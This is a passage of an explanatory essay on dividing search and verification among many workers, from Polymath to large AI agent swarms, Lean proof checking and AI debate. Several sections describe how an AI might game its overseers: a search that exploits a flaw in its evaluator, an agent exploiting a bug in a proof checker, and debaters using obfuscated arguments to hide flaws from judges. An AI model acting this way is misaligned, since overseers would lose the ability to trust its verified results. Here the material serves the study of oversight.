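The longest chain had 41 people and still failed. Their problem was about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9, so the program had to track which digits each number had used. One line wrongly recorded the first digit as unused, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. The group spent nearly seven hours on the problem, but each player had at most ten minutes to understand the program. Unlike a mistake in long multiplication, this one was visible only to a player who understood how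 the rest of the program used that record.

Players developed some tactics without being told to. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out dead ends so that later players could see what to skip. Some spent their turns tidying the notes and listing the next steps. One participant recalled spending a full ten-minute turn reading a ten-page document. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Any programmer could write that test without knowing what it was for, but the player who left the job had to understand the problem well enough to know that a fast test would help.

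Ought had not rigorously compared relay with solo work, so it concluded only that relay was "probably" less efficient for inexperienced players. Most players worked on only a few problems and might have improved with practice. The organiser later said it was unclear whether the failures came from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. A relay is also a single chain, whereas factored cognition uses a tree, and Ought built different software to study trees the following year. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against factored cognition, but it shows how easily a worker can spend a whole short turn catching up on earlier work.

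### A shared working memory

Mathematicians had more success with shared notes in 2009, when Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project. He wanted to know whether a large group could solve a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", as the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen quotes him in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. One case concerns noughts and crosses on a three-by-three board extended into many dimensions. With enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares, say 1%, must complete a line somewhere. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the proof relied on sophisticated tools from other fields, according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*. Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help him find a more elementary proof.

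In the Polymath project, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, containing 170,000 words, over 37 days, according to an article by Gowers and Nielsen quoted in Open Access News (2009). Gowers and Nielsen describe the project's blogs and wiki as a "collective short-term working memory" for exchanging and improving ideas. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people on the project's timeline of notable contributions. Gowers had originally hoped to prove an important special case by a particular approach, or to explain why that approach failed. The group found a proof of the full theorem by a different approach, so the discussion changed which subquestions people worked on.

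Reading the discussion's 170,000 words at 250 words a minute would take more than 11 hours, so a ten-minute worker could read about 1.5% of it. Polymath is good evidence that people can build a proof from many small written contributions, but its contributors were not short-lived workers. They could come back day after day, and some already knew the field well.

A few of the participants also did most of the work. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but "the number settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Scientific American puts the core group at six, all professional mathematicians. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) found in *The polymath project* that a small share of participants wrote most of the content, although nearly everyone contributed something influential, and that leadership was important to the project's success.

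In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared Polymath's research projects with spin-offs that used the same format to discuss Olympiad problems. Activity was more concentrated among a few participants in the research projects, which suggests that those projects depended more on leaders. A likely reason is that an Olympiad problem is small enough for everyone to keep the whole discussion in mind, whereas only a few people in a research project have time to do this and connect the contributions.

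Kloumann and colleagues also tested whether computer programs and graduate students in applied mathematics could recognise an important comment without knowing what it led to. Both had to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The best programs did about as well as the students and clearly better than simple baselines, though they did worse at this than at telling research comments from Olympiad ones. The content of a comment was a better predictor than the reactions to it. Important steps in mathematics may therefore be easier to recognise than the doughnut image that led to the skull in Picbreeder.

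Some later Polymath projects did much better than others. In Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Kittur called the original "a bit of a perfect storm" because it began when people happened to be experimenting with new ways to collaborate online.

### Ten thousand agents

AI agents read much faster than people, and a company can run thousands of them at once. In September 2026 OpenAI used them to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems with a prize of $1 million each. It concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a smooth force can make the speed of a fluid that starts at rest grow without limit in a finite time.

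OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the search went:

1. On 1 September, researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others tried to find a breakdown.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working together for about 50 hours, found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction).
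3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
4. Agents could send messages only within their own group. After some time, the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and write new prompts based on them.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this guidance found the proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean.

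The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Divided equally among 10,000 agents, that is 270 messages and about 13 million tokens each. Thirteen million tokens is more than 50 times the length of the whole Polymath discussion, so each agent could do a great deal of work even if its context was short.

People made several of the choices that are hardest for a tree of isolated workers. They noticed that the Euler result made one problem more promising than the others, and they arranged for ideas to pass between groups. People also provided much of the mathematical direction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the underlying strategy. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows, called layers, into a flow that breaks down, but the combined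 force was not smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize. Their work reduced the problem to the much more specific subquestion of how to build the same kind of layered flow with a smooth force.

The decision to start also depended on other people's work. OpenAI's researchers had heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They later realised that the rumours were about Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The pair had used several companies' models to prove a related result about the Euler equations. Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from that work. OpenAI says that neither saw it before its release, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumours led its researchers to think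 that these problems might be within reach.

The run shows that a very large group of agents can contribute to one long proof. It doesn't show how much the messages helped, because OpenAI reported no comparison with 10,000 agents each working alone. Such a comparison would be expensive. An OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars.

### One agent or several at the same cost

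Researchers have made that comparison on smaller tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested single agents against four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. In some teams the agents worked separately, in others they talked to each other, and in others a coordinator assigned the work. Each team had to share the number of steps that a single agent received:

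| Task | Success of one agent | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

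These changes are relative. The best team's absolute success rate in financial analysis was 63.1%. On that task, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting it. In the team, a coordinator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on discussing these steps.

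Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect teams to do worse. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. Writing I(Y; C) for the amount of information that C contains about Y, a standard theorem says that

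I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

A summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, agents had to combine several facts to answer a question, and single agents and teams had the same number of tokens for thinking. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, while teams that split the question into separate subtasks averaged 34.2%. They expect teams to become competitive when the context is so long or cluttered that a single agent uses it badly.

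The theorem matters less when the hard part is working out what the available information implies. The number 8051 already determines its factors, yet the message "try 83" is very useful to someone who hasn't found them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) makes the general point in *PACE* that the inequality applies to an ideal reasoner, whereas a limited one can gain from more computation, including computation spent on communicating.

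Having agents discuss their answers is often less effective than having them work independently. In 14 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents were right 71.5% of the time after debating, but a simple vote on their answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Across nine studies, teams beat a single attempt in 123 results, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several independent attempts.

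### When ideas add up

In most of those studies, each agent answered a question and then left. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents longer tasks and a shared log for findings and failures. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, five communicating agents solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. It took 33 separate agents to match the team. The agents used an older model. Newer models solve these games easily, but a model that often fails is more informative for testing whether communication helps.

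In one game, the team's advantage came from more than extra computing. A team of five agents finished the game in 65% of trials, while 64 separate agents all failed to finish it and a single agent with five times the usual number of moves finished it in at most 10% of trials. But when five agents had to share the moves normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent and never got past the first level. Kim and colleagues also made their teams share one agent's budget, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

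Park and colleagues traced how ideas passed between three agents who had to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle:

- An agent noticed that the existing method left gaps, and proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most filled squares. Its own program was so slow that the score barely changed for half an hour.
- Another agent read the description in the log, without looking at the code, and wrote a faster version. It then compared every way of turning each piece.
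- A third agent changed the rule to count contact with the walls of the rectangle as well.

On average, the pieces then filled 94.5% of the rectangle, up from about 80% before the new idea. The best of 60 agents working separately, with the same total working time as the 20 teams, reached 88.3%. The idea could be stated in one sentence, so it was easy to pass on. But other teams considered the same search and couldn't make it run fast enough, and the agent that succeeded needed time of its own to develop it.

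The agents also had a score they could use to check whether a colleague's change was an improvement. On command-line tasks, where feedback was less reliable, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. Park and colleagues conclude that discoveries accumulate when each agent has enough computing power to explore and can check which discoveries are worth adopting.

### What to keep and what to forget

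A new worker may be better off reading much less than Vaniver's scientist, who needed a week to read everything. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents made smaller changes as their histories grew. One team's edits soon shrank from about 150 lines each to about 30. The researchers then deleted every agent's notes and past attempts, kept only the best program so far, and restarted from it.

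They compared starting afresh with carrying on from the same point in a programming contest. Teams of four that kept their histories improved by 1.4% on average, while teams that started afresh improved by 9.2% for about 60% of the cost. There were only three runs of each, and the results varied a lot. But across four tasks, 32 of 36 fresh starts led to a new best program within the next round.

Here the state was narrow, because the best program already contained most of what earlier agents had learned. A half-finished proof contains much less, since it doesn't record which approaches failed or why. *RMA* (2026) compares agents working on research mathematics with either a structured, lasting record of the work or only summaries. Mathematicians who did not know which kind of memory the agents had used accepted 25 of 30 solutions from agents with the structured record and 16 of 30 from agents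 with only summaries. Vaniver was therefore right that a summary can leave out too much, but the result also supports Christiano's view that agents can share a wide state if they organise it well.

The agents in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) keep notes of this kind, recording which proofs worked, which statements were false, and which conventions to follow. A cheap agent first searches the library of known results and writes a memo, so the agent that writes the proof doesn't have to repeat the search. The first agent is much like the relay player who left a self-contained job for the next person.

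Shared notes can also spread mistakes, as the 41 programmers discovered. *Danus* (2026) warns that a badly managed shared memory can confuse agents and pass on errors, and proposes a shared graph of facts to prevent this. Checking each fact before others used it would have caught the programmers' bug, if someone had known what to test. A large memory is not enough either. In the tests in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the amount of accumulated work did not determine whether agents solved a problem.

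Much of science has no equivalent of the scores used to evaluate programs or the checkers used to verify proofs. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, took the main questions from three recent papers about neural networks and hid the findings. Six agents chose their own directions, ran experiments, and published short papers for one another to read. Their final reports recovered 62.7% of the hidden findings on average, compared with 15.4% for a system in which one agent delegated research tasks to others.

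This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, because the more successful system also mixed models from three companies and made each agent commit to a direction and regularly reconsider whether its work was worthwhile. Without those two rules, its score on one of the papers fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above the delegating system's 6.1%.

That paper was about whether a program that had learned to play a box-pushing game makes plans. The six agents usually found where the program represented its future moves, but they missed the deeper finding that it plans in both directions. Du and Chung report that the findings agents missed often required sustained work building on earlier discoveries. The delegating system had trouble much sooner, because it began by looking for the wrong things inside the program, which hampered its later experiments.

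## Can the search stay undivided if its result is checked piece by piece?

In the box-pushing study, the only way to check a finding was to do more research. When a quicker check exists, it may not matter whether anyone can divide the search. Christiano argued this in his 2018 exchange with Vaniver. If a person would solve a problem through a flash of insight, he said, a tree of workers can do a very large search instead. Some workers propose solutions, perhaps by sampling the ideas people tend to have, and others evaluate them. Anyone can write down the subquestion "Is proposal 4,812 a solution?" without understanding the problem.

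Suppose a mathematician has a one in a million chance of finding the right idea in any attempt. Ten million independent attempts will produce it ten times on average, and the chance that they all miss it is about 1 in 22,000. This answers the objection by rejecting its first premise, that some worker has to choose subquestions that lead to the solution.

But the evaluator now has to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly accepts one bad proposal in 10,000, it will accept about 1,000 bad ones along with the ten good ones, so 99% of the proposals it accepts will be wrong. Christiano also warned of something worse. A strong search may turn up a proposal that exploits a weakness in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. He hoped that the tree could put much more work into evaluating proposals than into producing them, and that evaluation would need only easier searches. **On this view, nobody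 has to decompose the work of finding a solution, but the tree does have to decompose the work of evaluating it securely.**

Supervisors lose something too. Someone who sees only finished proposals is judging results again, which Ought's process-based systems were meant to avoid.

### Seventeen million lines

The clearest success for this approach is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude found through weeks of often confused exploration. Alpöge released it only as Lean code. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. The files average about 97 lines each.

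Lean's kernel, a small central program, tests every step against fixed logical rules. It can test each lemma using only the definitions and results that came before it, so the checking is as finely divided as in long multiplication. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker processed nearly 1.5 million definitions and results in just over three minutes.

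The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Computers can do everything on this list except the first item.

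In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become good at finding bugs in the checkers, and that some people also worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He considered this worry theoretical, since he had not seen an agent try it without being told to. But it is a small version of Christiano's problem, and Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, because two independent programs are unlikely to contain the same bug. Breitner also wrote one with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Few other fields have an evaluator that anyone could strengthen in this way.

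### What people still have to read

A checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

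That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to notice. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers is about a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

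The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows what happens if you remove a condition. The function is zero at −2, so the statement is false without the condition about negative even numbers. The condition that s is not 1 is harmless but unnecessary. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the library's definition happens to give about −0.977. If it had given 0, the statement would have been false without that condition.

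Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that experts have not yet vetted as carefully as Lean's main library.

### Knowing that without knowing why

When Alpöge released the proof, nobody, including him, could explain it from beginning to end. He had a version in ordinary language but didn't publish it because it was unreadable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first put its length at more than 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and it was about 60,000.

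Anyone can still rely on the theorem, but a checker doesn't show which of the 819,000 results contain the main ideas and which are bookkeeping. Alpöge expects the method to work for a wider family of functions, and extending it requires knowing which steps depend on special features of the functions it already covers. Mathematicians also want to use the ideas on other problems.

People and AI systems began to divide the argument into understandable parts as soon as they had it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. Rubinstein used three companies' models to help write a 265-page guide, though it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than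 the original. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits the proof of one crucial estimate. A decomposition that people can follow is therefore emerging, but only after the problem was solved.

The lack of an explanation matters more for an engineering design or a research plan than for a theorem, whose statement specifies exactly what you can rely on. Nobody can list everything a bridge must withstand, so an engineer needs to know why the design works to judge when it might fail.

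### Flaws that nobody can find

When there is no proof checker, a supervisor can use debate instead and rely on an opponent to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano tried this with human debaters and judges and reported the results in *Debate update* (2020). They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could no longer exploit an ambiguous claim by changing its meaning later, because the opponent could question a copy of the debater who didn't know how the debate had continued. But they had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

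Prime numbers provide a simple example. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8051 leaves a remainder of 2,274, so 8051 can't be prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors. Related tests work on numbers hundreds of digits long that nobody knows how to factor.

Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses, she divides the range he picked in two and makes the same claim about each half. After 20 rounds there are about a million possible ranges, and a judge who inspects one will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

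Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more concerned that, for every physics question they had been studying, they seemed to be able to construct a dishonest argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one. If a debater makes ten independent claims that each have an even chance of being true, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is false, but she may have no more idea than her opponent which one.

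Honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that all have to be right. In those that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version of an argument that a person can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even if the version another AI system can judge is short.

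This problem is particularly serious for answers that come from insight. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert's reasons for believing something may look nothing like an argument a layperson could follow. An expert who recognises the answer at once may have to defend it with a long chain of unfamiliar steps, and her expertise may not help her find a mistake in them. Irving and colleagues' theorem about debate avoids this difficulty only by giving the debaters unlimited computing power.

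### Putting odds on every claim

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each possible answer is.
2. Alice divides the question into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how their truth is related.
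4. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses as many as she gains. Suppose she says that a number is prime and divides its possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob says that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but that one of the ten certainly contains one. His estimates imply that Alice's conclusion is false, though he doesn't know which range contains the factor. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't reliably pick a range where his estimate is far off.

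Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that some Bob can withstand any dishonest Alice without using vastly more computing power than she does. However, the computation he needs grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so splits have to be small. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs correct answers that are infeasible to compute, so developers would have to find him through training.

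Bob could also defeat an honest Alice's correct argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. To prevent this, the argument has to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number, however the errors are related.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug found that it works. Suppose 8 of 12 did. At least two of those eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. In a proof with 12 essential steps, one error is enough to invalidate the proof, so ρ is 12 and the limit is 12% if each step has the same 1% chance of being wrong.

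The difference grows with each round of debate, because the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal is roughly proportional to ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that factor is about 1,000 for ρ = 4 and 250,000 for ρ = 12.

The method remains safe without stability because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, but it rejects some correct arguments. Alice also has to know the answers to all her subclaims, and an expert with a sudden intuition may not know them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and their own method for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

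In software, for example, Bob might not find a bug in Alice's program but could say which parts probably contain one. Alice would then have to provide enough tests to make the program credible even if some of them were unreliable.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability incorrectly. It still lists practical experiments with language models as the central open question. Earlier experiments with simpler kinds of debate showed some signs that debate helps models judge answers more accurately, but they didn't test whether the new rules prevent obfuscation.

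### Which work can people divide?

Finding an answer and checking it can be easy or hard to divide independently of each other:

| Work | Dividing the search | Dividing the check |
|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | Easy, because the digits determine the split | Easy, line by line |
| Proving a hard theorem in Lean | Hard until someone has the main ideas | Easy, except for reading the statement |
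| Improving a program that has a score | Often possible, by trying many versions at once | Easy, but only for what the score measures |
| Deciding whether a drug works | Easy, study by study | Possible if a few bad studies can't change the answer |
| Making a long informal argument in which every step matters | Often hard | Unreliable, because a flaw may be impossible to locate |
| Choosing a research plan | Often hard | Hard until there are results |

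A single project can include several of these. When a city compares two transit designs, a mistake in the price of one station probably won't change which design is cheaper. But if the planners overlook an important risk, the judge may have no item to check that would reveal it.
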